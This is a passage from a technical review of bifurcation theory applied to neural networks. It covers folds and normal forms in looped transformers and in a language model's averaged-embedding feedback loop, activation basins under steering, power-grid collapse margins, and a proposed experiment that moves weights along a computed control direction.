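Kim had to leave one multiplier out of this analysis. The networks subtract the average from their internal state, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't affect the computation. The added amount fades at a rate fixed by the architecture, and the excluded multiplier describes that rate. Away from the fold, this multiplier can be among the largest, although it carries no information about what the network learned.

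Near a fold, the state follows the normal form u → u + gε + qu², where ε is the distance of the evidence e from its critical value. The coefficient q is the same as in the earlier derivation for weights. The coefficient g is lᵀ∂F/∂e, where l is again the left critical eigenvector and F is one step of the network.

Before the fold, ε is negative and the rule has a stable fixed point whose multiplier is 2√(gq|ε|) below one. After the fold there is no fixed point, and a state that starts at u = 0 escapes after about (π/2)/√(gqε) steps, as in the ghost model. In the one-neuron network with w = 2, g is 0.5 and q has magnitude 1.41, so at a distance of 0.001 from the fold the formula gives a multiplier 0.053 below one, which matches the gap calculated directly in the previous section.

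Multiplying the escape time by the shortfall at the same distance on the other side of the fold cancels g and q and gives π. Kim checked these predictions in seven fold networks without fitting any parameters. The uncertainties are standard deviations across the networks.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the shortfall | 0.5 | 0.5004 ± 0.0019 |
| Shortfall, relative to the prediction | 1 | 1.0016 ± 0.0082 |
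| Exponent of the escape time | −0.5 | −0.4997 ± 0.0092 |
| Escape time, relative to the prediction | 1 | 1.0063 ± 0.0255 |
| Escape time × shortfall | 3.1416 | 3.146 ± 0.017 |

The rows do not all test the same thing. Every generic fold has these exponents, so they confirm the type of bifurcation but don't test g or q. The product in the last row tests whether a single variable is enough to describe the dynamics, and it too would be correct even with the wrong g. Only the second and fourth rows test the derivatives, and they test only the product gq.

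Kim also predicted how many problems would remain unsolved after a limited number of iterations. If the evidence levels are spread evenly from the fold upwards, the unsolved share should fall as the inverse square of the number of iterations, so doubling the iterations leaves a quarter as many unsolved. Kim ran 84,000 problems on the seven networks. At the point where the predicted unsolved share was 1%, the networks left between 0.70% and 1.10% unsolved.

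### Equal accuracy, different bifurcations

These predictions apply only to networks with a fold, and a network's accuracy does not indicate whether it has one. Kim's ten networks, trained from different initialisations at one data setting, all reached an accuracy of 1.000, but only five had folds. Four others, one rigid and three monostable, had neither a fold nor a Neimark–Sacker crossing for a normal form to describe. The remaining network had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where the fold's law for escape times had no counterpart.

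The type of bifurcation is also hard to tell from a network at rest. Kim's measure of rotation in the dynamics overlapped between the two types, ranging from 0.067 to 0.140 in the fold networks and from 0.098 to 0.190 in the Neimark–Sacker networks. A complex pair of multipliers can also meet on the real axis as the evidence grows and then split into two real ones, one of which may reach a fold. Among the networks with two stable states, all those with a real leading multiplier at rest had folds, but so did some with a complex pair. Being sure of the type requires following the fixed point to the bifurcation.

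Limiting the multipliers of the map's linear part, a common safeguard, also does not guarantee that the state always settles. The architecture kept those multipliers at or below 0.90, but the multipliers of the full map still reached one.

Eight of the ten networks had their final type of bifurcation by step 250. The loss then fell by a further factor of 4 to 24, so these networks kept improving at the task while the type stayed the same.

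### A language model fed its own averaged output

Ordinary text generation has no multipliers because its state is made of discrete tokens. Jones (2026) avoided this problem in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* by feeding back an average instead of a token.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine the tokens' probabilities. In ordinary generation, a program picks one token, and the model reads that token's embedding, the vector that represents it, as its next input. Jones instead averaged the embeddings of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

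F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x) eₜ, with pₜ(x) proportional to exp(zₜ(x)/T).

Here x is the current input vector, eₜ is the embedding of token t, zₜ is its score, and T is the temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score.

Jones studied Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights, in the most detail. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the previous one in the single position after the prompt. The state is therefore always a vector of 896 numbers, and the same smooth map acts on it at every step.

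The second control was the strength α of a steering vector. To build the vector, Jones took the model's average activation halfway through the network on eight philosophical sentences and subtracted its average on eight neutral ones. Jones added this vector at every position, scaled so that at α = 0.07 its length was 7% of a typical activation's. The weights stayed the same.

Depending on T and α, the loop either settles into a repeating text or wanders chaotically. One of the repeating texts is "is it is it", a cycle of two states. Each state is a fixed point of the two-step map, so the theory of fixed points applies to that map. At T = 0.77, the cycle disappears in a fold when α rises past 0.0628. At α = 0.070, it is stable only between a flip at T ≈ 0.31 and a fold at T ≈ 0.67. Jones traced folds and flips like these along curves in the plane of T and α, the counterpart of the fold curve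 in the plane of w and b for the one-neuron network.

At the first of these folds, the critical multiplier equals one to twelve decimal places, and the next largest has size 0.037. Displacements in the other 895 directions therefore shrink by a factor of about 27 or more every two steps, which is why an equation in one variable can describe the loop.

The loop also passes the first of the previous section's four tests, since it has coexisting stable states. At α = 0.0642 and T = 0.70, it writes "is it" from one starting state and repeats "The existence" from another. A computer-assisted proof that bounds every rounding error shows that, at a nearby setting, two such cycles exist and both attract nearby states.

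Thom's theorem would not have been enough here, because it covers only systems that descend an energy. If the transformer passed its input straight to the output, this model's loop would lower an energy at every step and could not cycle. The cycles exist because the trained network breaks this structure. Among them, Jones found a sequence of flip bifurcations in which "The existence" repeatedly doubles its period. The last measured ratio between successive gaps separating the doublings was 4.6688, compared with the Feigenbaum constant of 4.6692.

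The printed text may not show the dynamics here, just as accuracy did not show the type of bifurcation in Kim's networks. Jones found 182 chaotic settings on one line through the control plane. In 65 of them, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities never settled into a cycle.

### Forecasts fixed before the runs

When the "is it" cycle vanishes, it leaves a ghost that the state takes many steps to pass. Jones calculated the two coefficients of the normal form, with α in the role of Kim's evidence, as g = −4.83 and q = −25.4. With these values, the normal form predicts how many two-step iterations the state needs to cross a short channel around the ghost. At 3, 10, 30 and 100 millionths past the fold, it predicted 144, 71, 34 and 14 iterations, and the network took exactly that many.

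Jones had developed the explanation on this fold, so a fairer test needed new ones. Jones located four more and wrote down the forecasts before running the test trajectories. For each fold, Jones used four distances and three starting points, making 48 passages in total. The starting points were at the entrance to the channel, in the middle, and at the entrance but displaced sideways in a direction that should not matter.

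The normal form gives two slightly different forecasts, one from iterating the equation step by step and the other from treating the motion as continuous and integrating. In the first stage, with two folds, Jones made the step-by-step forecast the main one, and it came within one iteration in 23 of 24 cases. The continuous forecast succeeded in all 24, so Jones made it the main one for the second stage, where it succeeded in 18 of 24. The headline figure of 42 out of 48 is for the continuous forecast over both stages.

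All six misses occurred at one fold, which belongs to a cycle of six states. For passages that start at the entrance, the table compares this fold with the other fold of the second stage, which is also a fold of "is it". Jones chose the distances so that both folds had the same forecasts.

| Forecast (iterations) | Two-state cycle | Six-state cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 22.4 | 23 | 22 |
| 44.3 | 45 | 42 |
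| 85.3 | 86 | 81 |
| 154.7 | 155 | 149 |

The passages that missed the forecast were 3.1% to 5.2% shorter than predicted. At this fold, the state crossed the first half of the channel faster than the normal form predicts, while passages that began in the middle matched the forecast. The cause could be higher-order terms that the normal form omits or the curvature of the centre manifold, but the test does not determine which.

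Some of the successes were easy, because seven of the first stage's forecasts were for five iterations or fewer, where an error of more than one iteration would have been relatively large. But the longer forecasts were also accurate, and the misses were close.

The normal form explains less about where the loop spends its time. Jones also wanted to explain why the settings with repeating text crowd towards the fold. They do so roughly as the inverse square of the number of "is it"-like pairs in the text, as the normal form suggests. But the size of the effect depends on where the state re-enters the channel after each excursion, which the normal form does not supply, and Jones treats the law as empirical.

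### From the feedback loop to ordinary text

Ordinary generation lacks the features that make this loop tractable. The context grows with each token, so the map changes from step to step, and the model receives a single token, usually sampled, instead of an average. Even at zero temperature, Jones's loop corresponds to a model whose only input is the fixed prompt and its own last token. Kim's looped transformers differ from both because they repeatedly update an internal state without converting it to token probabilities in between.

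Jones measured the effect of some of these differences. Near the fold, the slow phases lasted 120 steps on average with the exact mean embedding, but 7.8 steps when Jones instead averaged over eight randomly drawn tokens and 10.5 with 64. Sampling noise therefore hides most of the slowing that the normal form predicts. Longer memory also made chaos more common in Qwen2.5-7B, which was chaotic at about a third of the temperatures tested when it read only its last average, but at more than four-fifths when it read the last 8 or 16.

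Jones also found no sign that the loop's dynamics affected ordinary answers. Jones used slight steering to change whether the feedback loop for a given multiplication problem was chaotic, then had the model answer the problem normally. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher when the loop was chaotic (95% interval −0.36 to 1.08).

Jones advises people who steer continuous-feedback systems to map the bifurcations first rather than assume that behaviour changes smoothly with steering strength. This is good advice for methods such as Soft Thinking, which feeds averaged embeddings back while a model reasons, but whether it applies to ordinary generation is unknown. The detailed work on folds also comes from the half-billion-parameter model. Jones found chaos and repeating texts in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but did not compute normal forms for the largest ones.

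### Activation basins in a single pass

A single forward pass has no loop, but its layers still act on the activations one after another, and they might pull activations towards preferred regions. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*.

They took an activation from real text and traced a circle of vectors of the same length through it. They passed every point on the circle through a block of a few layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. The layers bring neighbouring activations closer together, relative to the surroundings, where the output moves slowly, and push them apart where it moves fast.

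The two activations in a pair from real text typically lay in separate slow regions with a fast barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance tended to share a slow region. A classifier that used only the height of the barrier separated real pairs from artificial ones with a score between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finlayson and colleagues call the slow regions basins and interpret them as a form of error correction.

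Steering appears to move activations between these basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin and those from compliant answers into another. Moving a single activation into the refusal basin, at the first position of the answer to a harmless question, made the model refuse to answer.

They also ran a quantitative test, steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. A fixed steering strength can overshoot or undershoot the Chinese basin, so they chose the strength separately for each activation, aiming for the point where the output moved most slowly. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were still not Chinese.

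| Choice of strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strength | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Aimed at the basin | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each activation | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Finlayson and colleagues had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia text. Aiming at the basin helped only a little on that text and more on other text. The improvement is evidence that the basins affect the output, but the last row shows that the lowest-speed point is often not the best target.

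The slow regions may also have other explanations. Da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, point out that a weak response to small perturbations may reflect learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to the lower-dimensional surface where they normally lie. They still find that models treat the directions of candidate features differently from other directions.

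These basins are not basins of attraction in the sense used for Kim's or Jones's loops, where two starting points share a basin if repeating the same map indefinitely takes both to the same stable state. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Benedek and Török, 2026) distinguishes between the path a model's state takes from one generated token to the next and the path one token's state takes through the layers. The second path has no single map to repeat, because each layer has its own weights.

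Some dynamical tools work despite this. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, measured how much a network stretches a small change in its input, averaged over the layers on a logarithmic scale. They trained small, fully connected networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The stretching was strongest along ridges that followed the boundary between the two classes, and the networks classified inputs on either side of a ridge differently. Adding layers sharpened the ridges, while widening the layers made them fade.

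If each of four layers doubles small differences at a boundary, together they multiply those differences by 16. Twenty such layers would multiply them by about a million, making the change at the boundary very steep but still smooth. In Storm and colleagues' networks, the total stretching levelled off with depth, since a network needs only enough stretching to separate neighbouring training examples from different classes.

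Treating layers as time is therefore a useful way to picture barriers and to see why steering can have a threshold. But it does not provide a fixed point, a multiplier or a critical eigenvector, and Finlayson and colleagues computed none of these. Without them, we have no normal form to test and cannot identify a control direction in the sense of bifurcation theory.

### From a chosen control to the weights

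Kim varied the evidence, Jones varied the temperature and the steering strength, and Finlayson and colleagues varied the steering. Their results show the effects of changing these quantities, but not which weights could be changed to produce the same effects. For a fold in a loop, though, most of the calculation needed to identify those weights is already done.

Kim's coefficient g = lᵀ∂F/∂e measures how strongly the evidence pushes the state along the critical direction. Replacing the derivative with respect to the evidence by one with respect to the weights gives n = lᵀ∂F/∂θ, which is the control direction at a fold. The eigenvector l and the coefficient q stay the same, because they do not depend on which control we vary. If the evidence and the weights both change, the rule becomes

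u → u + gε + n·δθ + qu².

The fold is where the two added terms cancel, so a small weight change δθ should shift the critical evidence by −(n·δθ)/g. We can check this in the one-neuron network by treating the bias b as the evidence. At w = 2, the entry of n for w is 0.354 and g is 0.5, so raising w to 2.1 should lower the critical bias by 0.071. The exact calculation gives a fall of 0.072, from −0.533 to −0.604.

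Computing n for Kim's fold networks would take one backward pass through a single iteration, since Kim has already found the folds and their eigenvectors. In the "is it" cycle in Jones's loop, each weight acts in both steps, so the derivative is the weight's direct effect in the second step plus its effect in the first step multiplied by the derivative of the second step with respect to its input. This takes more computation but is still feasible for half a billion weights.

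Jones's steering is equivalent to a restricted weight change, because adding αv to the activations at every position has the same effect as adding αv to a bias at that layer's output. The coefficient −4.83 is therefore the slope along one line in the 896-dimensional space of biases. There is little reason to think the philosophy vector gives the steepest slope. In one scan, steering along it made 6.8% of the control plane chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length gave 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5%. The full derivative with respect to the biases would show which combination of them moves the fold fastest.

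Some looped transformers even use the required weight derivative in training. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes models whose internal state settles at a fixed point z\*, and gives its response to the weights as

dz\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the derivative of F with respect to the state. Near a fold, this response becomes very large and depends almost entirely on n. But the training method assumes that the map shrinks all distances, which excludes folds, and it approximates the inverse by the first few terms of I + J + J² + …. With a critical multiplier of 0.99, ten terms recover only about a tenth of the response along the critical direction. An approximation that works well for training could therefore miss most of the effect that matters near a bifurcation.

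Hazelden and Shea-Brown come closest to closing the gap because they differentiate with respect to all the weights, but their networks are recurrent, not transformers. Even they used an input as the control parameter in their largest example, a network trained on 15 tasks. They gradually changed the signal that separates remembering from responding and measured how sensitive the activations were to the weights. In the one task where they also tracked the fixed points, the sensitivity peaked in the same range of the signal where the fixed points changed stability.

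No published study appears to have computed the control direction of a bifurcation in a transformer's weights. If someone computes it for Jones's loop, the result may hold for only one prompt. Jones mapped the chaotic settings for 19 prompts, and the overlap between the original prompt's settings and those of the other 18 ranged from 1% to 37%. The folds probably also move when the prompt changes, and a weight change that shifts a fold for one prompt could have a different effect for another.

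## Does moving the weights along the computed direction change behaviour as predicted?

Before moving a network's weights along a control direction, we have to decide how to compare a change in one weight with a change in another. Bifurcation theory determines the surface in weight space where the behaviour changes, but the shortest route to that surface depends on how we measure distance.

### The fastest direction depends on the measure of distance

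Suppose we replace the bias b in the one-neuron network with cβ, where c is a fixed number and β is the new adjustable weight. The rule h → tanh(wh + cβ) gives the same functions and has the same folds, but one unit of β changes b by c. At the fold with w = 2, the fastest direction in (w, β) is (0.707, c), which is (0.707, c²) in (w, b).

| c | Fastest direction in w and b | What mostly changes |
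|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.707, 0.01) | w |
| 1 | (0.707, 1) | both |
| 10 | (0.707, 100) | b |

More generally, let the squared size of a weight change be δθᵀGδθ, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero change a positive size. The direction that approaches the surface fastest is then G⁻¹n. For any direction d with n·d > 0, some G satisfies Gd = n, which makes d the fastest. The bifurcation alone therefore rules out only the directions that run along the surface or away from it. But n·δθ does not depend on G, so the theory still predicts how much closer a given weight change brings the network to the fold.

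Plain distance sets G to the identity matrix, which assumes, as ordinary gradient descent does, that changes of the same size count equally in every weight. That assumption is hard to defend in a ReLU network, where doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the gradient but not the function.

If G is the Fisher information matrix, it measures a weight change by its effect on the outputs, so renaming or rescaling the weights makes no difference. But this assumes that the recorded outputs include everything that matters. For example, the one-neuron network with w = 2 and b = −0.4 settles at an activation of 0.873. If we raise w and lower b by 0.873 times as much, the activation stays the same, but the state's multiplier climbs from 0.48 to 1, and the state reaches a fold at w = 4.21 and b = −2.33. If we record only the settled activation, each of these steps has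 zero size under the Fisher measure, so the fold is at distance zero. Recording how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance would give the steps a nonzero size.

A third option is the optimiser's own scaling. The widely used optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights whose recent gradients were small count as easy to change. This assumes that recent training shows which weights are important, and the measure shifts as training continues. Hazelden and Shea-Brown caution that adaptive methods that take little compute may not capture the geometry that matters near a bifurcation.

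### Closest bifurcations in power grids

Power engineers face the same choice, but their parameters are often loads in comparable units. The two-parameter example that Dobson used to illustrate the search for a closest bifurcation has one generator feeding one load. The load draws real power P, which does useful work, and reactive power Q, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Its voltage V and phase angle α settle where

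−4V sin α = P and 4V cos α − 4V² = Q.

Eliminating α leaves a quadratic equation for V². Its two solutions meet when

Q = 1 − P²/4,

and above this curve there is no equilibrium. In a real grid, losing the equilibrium in this way leads to voltage collapse, a runaway fall in voltage that causes blackouts.

From the operating point P = 0.5 and Q = 0.3, the grid reaches the collapse curve if P alone rises by 1.17 or Q alone rises by 0.64. The shortest route to the curve has length 0.61 and ends at P = 0.703 and Q = 0.877. The normal there is (0.331, 0.943), so a unit of reactive power (Q) moves the grid almost three times as far toward collapse as a unit of real power (P). An operator would move away from collapse most efficiently by changing the loads in the direction opposite to this normal. Dobson's method finds only a locally closest point, so a grid close to several parts of the surface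 needs searches from several starting directions. Dobson also notes that Jarjis and Galiana's 1981 calculation, which mixed load powers with voltages, used a non-Euclidean distance.

In *Voltage Collapse Margin Sensitivity Methods applied to the Power System*, Greene and Dobson (1998) tested the normal vector on a 40-node model of the grid in southwest England. They raised the load in fixed proportions from 3,575 megawatts until the model collapsed at 5,380, a margin of 1,805. The left eigenvector at the collapse had its largest entries at the Indian Queens node. By their formula, each extra megawatt of load there should reduce the margin by about 2.9 megawatts.

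They then raised and lowered the load at Indian Queens by up to 50 megawatts, about 17%, and recomputed the margin to collapse each time. The linear predictions closely matched these margins, slightly better for increases than for reductions. Reducing the load by more than 3 megawatts caused another generator to reach its limit before the collapse. This changed the model's equations, but the resulting error was insignificant.

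Neural networks lack this kind of evidence, which combines a computed direction, a numerical forecast of how far a parameter change moves the threshold, and a check of that forecast. The check compares the linear approximation with the full model, not the model with the real grid. That limitation doesn't apply to a neural network, because its trained weights give the exact equations. But grid engineers know which equilibrium matters, because the grid is operating at it, and which kind of collapse to look for. Greene and Dobson found that locating the collapse was the hardest part of the computation and that the sensitivities were quick to calculate. The same is probably true of a large network, which may have many fixed points and no obvious way to tell which one underlies a given behaviour.

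### Gradient descent on two competing subtasks

In the closest existing test in neural networks, gradient descent determined the weight changes. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained one recurrent network on two subtasks with a shared two-number output. Runs from two outer groups of starting states had to settle at two different fixed points, while runs from a central group had to approach a stable cycle.

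Their theory of learning near a bifurcation includes a rule for which subtask improves. Let φ be the pattern of activation changes that the bifurcation amplifies. For each subtask m, let aₘ be the inner product of φ with the gradient of that subtask's loss with respect to the activations, so that adding a little of φ raises the loss if aₘ is positive. Gradient descent on the combined loss moves the activations along −aφ, where a is the sum of the aₘ. Each subtask's loss then changes at the rate

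−c aₘ a,

where c is the squared length of ∂μ/∂θ, the gradient of the bifurcation parameter. If aₘ is 3 for the fixed points and −1 for the orbit, a is 2. The fixed-point loss falls at a rate of 6c, and the orbit loss rises at a rate of 2c.

The network's training followed this pattern. It learned the fixed points abruptly near step 8,800, while the orbit loss rose and stayed high for much longer. It eventually learned both, so the delay was not due to a lack of capacity. Hazelden and Shea-Brown compared the predicted and observed loss changes at the main events in training. Most agreed closely, but a few were far apart. They attribute these misses to other directions that had become important, or to interaction between those directions and the critical one. That is plausible, but they infer it from the misses themselves, and it would be stronger if they had identified the unreliable events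 before comparing.

The rule is also fairly easy to satisfy. A small enough gradient step always lowers the combined loss, so at least one of the two subtasks must improve whatever the mechanism. The inner product of a subtask's ordinary weight gradient with the combined gradient also gives the exact first-order change in that subtask's loss, without bifurcation theory. The agreement is good evidence that a single pattern accounts for most of what the gradients do near these events, but it does not show that knowing the pattern is more useful than knowing the gradients.

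Hazelden and Shea-Brown also intervened in training. Near a bifurcation, gradient descent can take steps that are much too long along the few weight directions to which the activations respond most strongly. At every update, they found those directions, rescaled the step along each according to the strength of the response, and left the rest of the step unchanged. Large jumps in loss remained when they corrected only the strongest direction, but correcting three directions made the loss fall smoothly and steadily over the period they compared.

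We would expect three directions if the fixed-point event contributes one and the orbit contributes two, but Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not match the corrected directions to those events. They also found the directions by measuring sensitivity, without using a normal form, so the result supports Anderson and Transtrum's approach at least as well as it supports the normal-form approach. They compared their method only with uncorrected training and the one-direction version, so shortening every long step might have worked too.

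Hazelden and Shea-Brown varied only an input in their 15-task network, so it does not test a weight change. They tracked the fixed points in one task, MemoryPro, which requires the network to retain a stimulus before responding. Every run converged to one fixed point when the input was set for responding, but when it was set for remembering, runs settled at different places around a ring, and the place stored the stimulus. Sensitivity to the weights peaked between these settings, and the other 14 tasks also had bands of high sensitivity. Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn that a peak need not mark a bifurcation, because changes in other slow dynamics can also produce a peak. Even the MemoryPro transition doesn't fit the theory neatly, because the theory assumes an isolated event, whereas a continuous ring of fixed points has a multiplier of one at every point.

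### Distance, neighbouring bifurcations and side effects

The theory predicts a threshold for every direction, not only the fastest. If the shortest distance to the surface is s\*, a move at an angle ϑ to the control direction should cross the surface after s\*/cos ϑ. The table shows a test of this in the one-neuron network, starting from w = 2 and b = −0.4. The predictions use the normal to the surface at the fold reached by lowering b alone.

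| Move | Predicted threshold | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Along the control direction | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Lower w alone | 0.188 | 0.193 |
| Lower w and raise b by half as much | 0.72 | none |

The first two predictions are accurate, but the third predicts a jump that does not happen. The third path comes within about 0.05 of the fold curve, measured in b, but then passes around the cusp at w = 1, where the curve ends, so the activation changes smoothly throughout. Success with a short move therefore does not guarantee that a longer one will work.

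In larger networks, the predictions may be reliable only for very small moves along the computed direction. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) warns that the parameter settings for which a looped model settles stably can form narrow slivers instead of broad, rounded regions. In a sliver, a move intended to cross one boundary may reach another first. A path will almost never hit a bifurcation of higher codimension exactly, as Essex and colleagues note, but passing near one can still make a one-variable approximation inaccurate.

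If we know the normal n₂ of a neighbouring surface, we can keep the distance to that surface constant, to first order, by subtracting the part of the move that lies along n₂. This stops working as the two normals become parallel, because the subtraction removes nearly the whole move.

A weight change that crosses only the intended surface can still alter other behaviours, because they use the same weights. The Fisher measure G describes how much a weight change alters the outputs on a set of tasks we want to preserve. To first order, the direction G⁻¹n reaches the surface with the least disturbance to those tasks, but it protects only the tasks in the set. For a model with half a billion weights, G is too large to write out, so in practice we would have to approximate it. Some weight changes may not affect the chosen tasks, so G also needs a small added penalty on every change to be invertible.

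### The nearest experiments on language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have moved a language model's weights along a direction derived from a bifurcation. Jones and Kim varied other controls, and the rank-one adapters in the emergent misalignment research got their direction from ordinary training.

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) offers a useful model for the control conditions. Its experiments altered the upper tail of the weight matrices' spectra, which contains their strongest components, and measured the damage to retrieving information and binding items together. They also included five control interventions with matched spectra, to check whether this part of the weights mattered specifically. Altering the upper tail did more damage than the average control, although the amount varied widely between models and tasks. Beating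 the average of five controls is weak evidence, however, since even an intervention no different from the controls would have a one-in-six chance of doing more damage than all five.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives a formula for how many acceptable outputs a language model produces before it tips into undesirable ones. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13, which shows why threshold forecasts should also be compared with a simple rule. The reported p-value of 0.0003 is for 15 correct out of 16, after excluding two borderline cases, and matches a comparison with a coin toss. The paper's method for steering the tipping point changes the earlier conversation, not the weights.

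### A decisive test

A decisive test would start with a network whose fold someone has already located, such as one of Kim's looped transformers or the "is it" cycle in Jones's feedback loop. Jones's loop is more interesting because it uses a released language model. At the fold, the researchers would compute n by differentiating the two-step map with respect to all the weights. They would then lower the steering strength slightly to make the cycle stable again, and try to destroy it by changing only the weights.

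With the steering strength 0.0001 below the fold and g = −4.83, Jones's coefficients imply that the cycle should vanish when n·δθ reaches about −0.00048. The researchers would convert this threshold into a step length for each test direction and publish the forecasts before changing any weights. They would then move the weights in small increments, hold them fixed at each one, and solve for the cycle again. Past the threshold, they would also check whether the time spent near where the cycle had been agrees with the normal form. Repeating the test from several starting distances from the fold would show whether the forecast error shrinks as the fold gets closer, as it should if curvature causes the error.

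The comparison directions need some care:

- **Random directions.** In a model with half a billion weights, the component of a typical random direction along n is about 1/22,000 of its length. At equal size it will therefore do almost nothing to the fold, and beating it proves little. A better control would match the size and spectrum of the computed change within each weight matrix. With 99 such controls, an ineffective direction would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating them all.
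- **The loss gradient.** The researchers would define a loss for the cycle's output and take its gradient at the starting weights. Close to the fold, this should be nearly parallel to n, so the two directions may work equally well. The difference is in the forecast. In the one-neuron network at b = −0.4, the gradient suggests that lowering b by 0.133 will reduce the activation from 0.873 to about 0.81. The activation actually reaches 0.707 at that point, and any further decrease in b sends it to about −0.99.
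- **A fine-tuning direction.** The researchers would train a copy of the model to stop producing the cycle, take the total weight change, and rescale it to equal size. Its predicted threshold is s\*/cos ϑ, so a direction with a cosine of 0.1 should have to go ten times as far.
- **Fine-tuning with the component along n removed.** This direction may still change many outputs, but to first order it should not destroy the cycle. It is the most informative control, because it separates crossing the fold from disturbing the model in general.

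"Equal size" should mean equal under plain distance and, in a second comparison, under either the Fisher measure or the optimiser's scaling. Otherwise a favourable choice of units could decide the result. It would also help to compare the size with that of a familiar change. Jones notes that a steering strength of about 0.043 reproduces the natural contrast between the philosophical and neutral sentences, so the fold at 0.0628 is about 1.5 times as large. For weights, the reference could be the length of the total change made by an ordinary fine-tuning run.

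Numerical noise could be mistaken for an effect of moving the weights. Jones found that changing how the computer grouped runs into batches altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, even at double precision, but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The test should therefore start from a periodic loop, keep the batch layout fixed, and store the weights at high precision so that rounding doesn't erase a very small change to them.

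The researchers would also measure the model's ordinary answers and its loops for other prompts before and after each move. If the cycle vanishes at the predicted step and these hardly change, the direction is both correct and useful for control. If the cycle vanishes at that step but the ordinary answers get worse, the theory correctly predicts the threshold but does not give a practical way to steer the model. An error in the threshold that does not shrink closer to the fold would count against the theory itself, as would a cycle that vanishes just as early when the move has no component along n.
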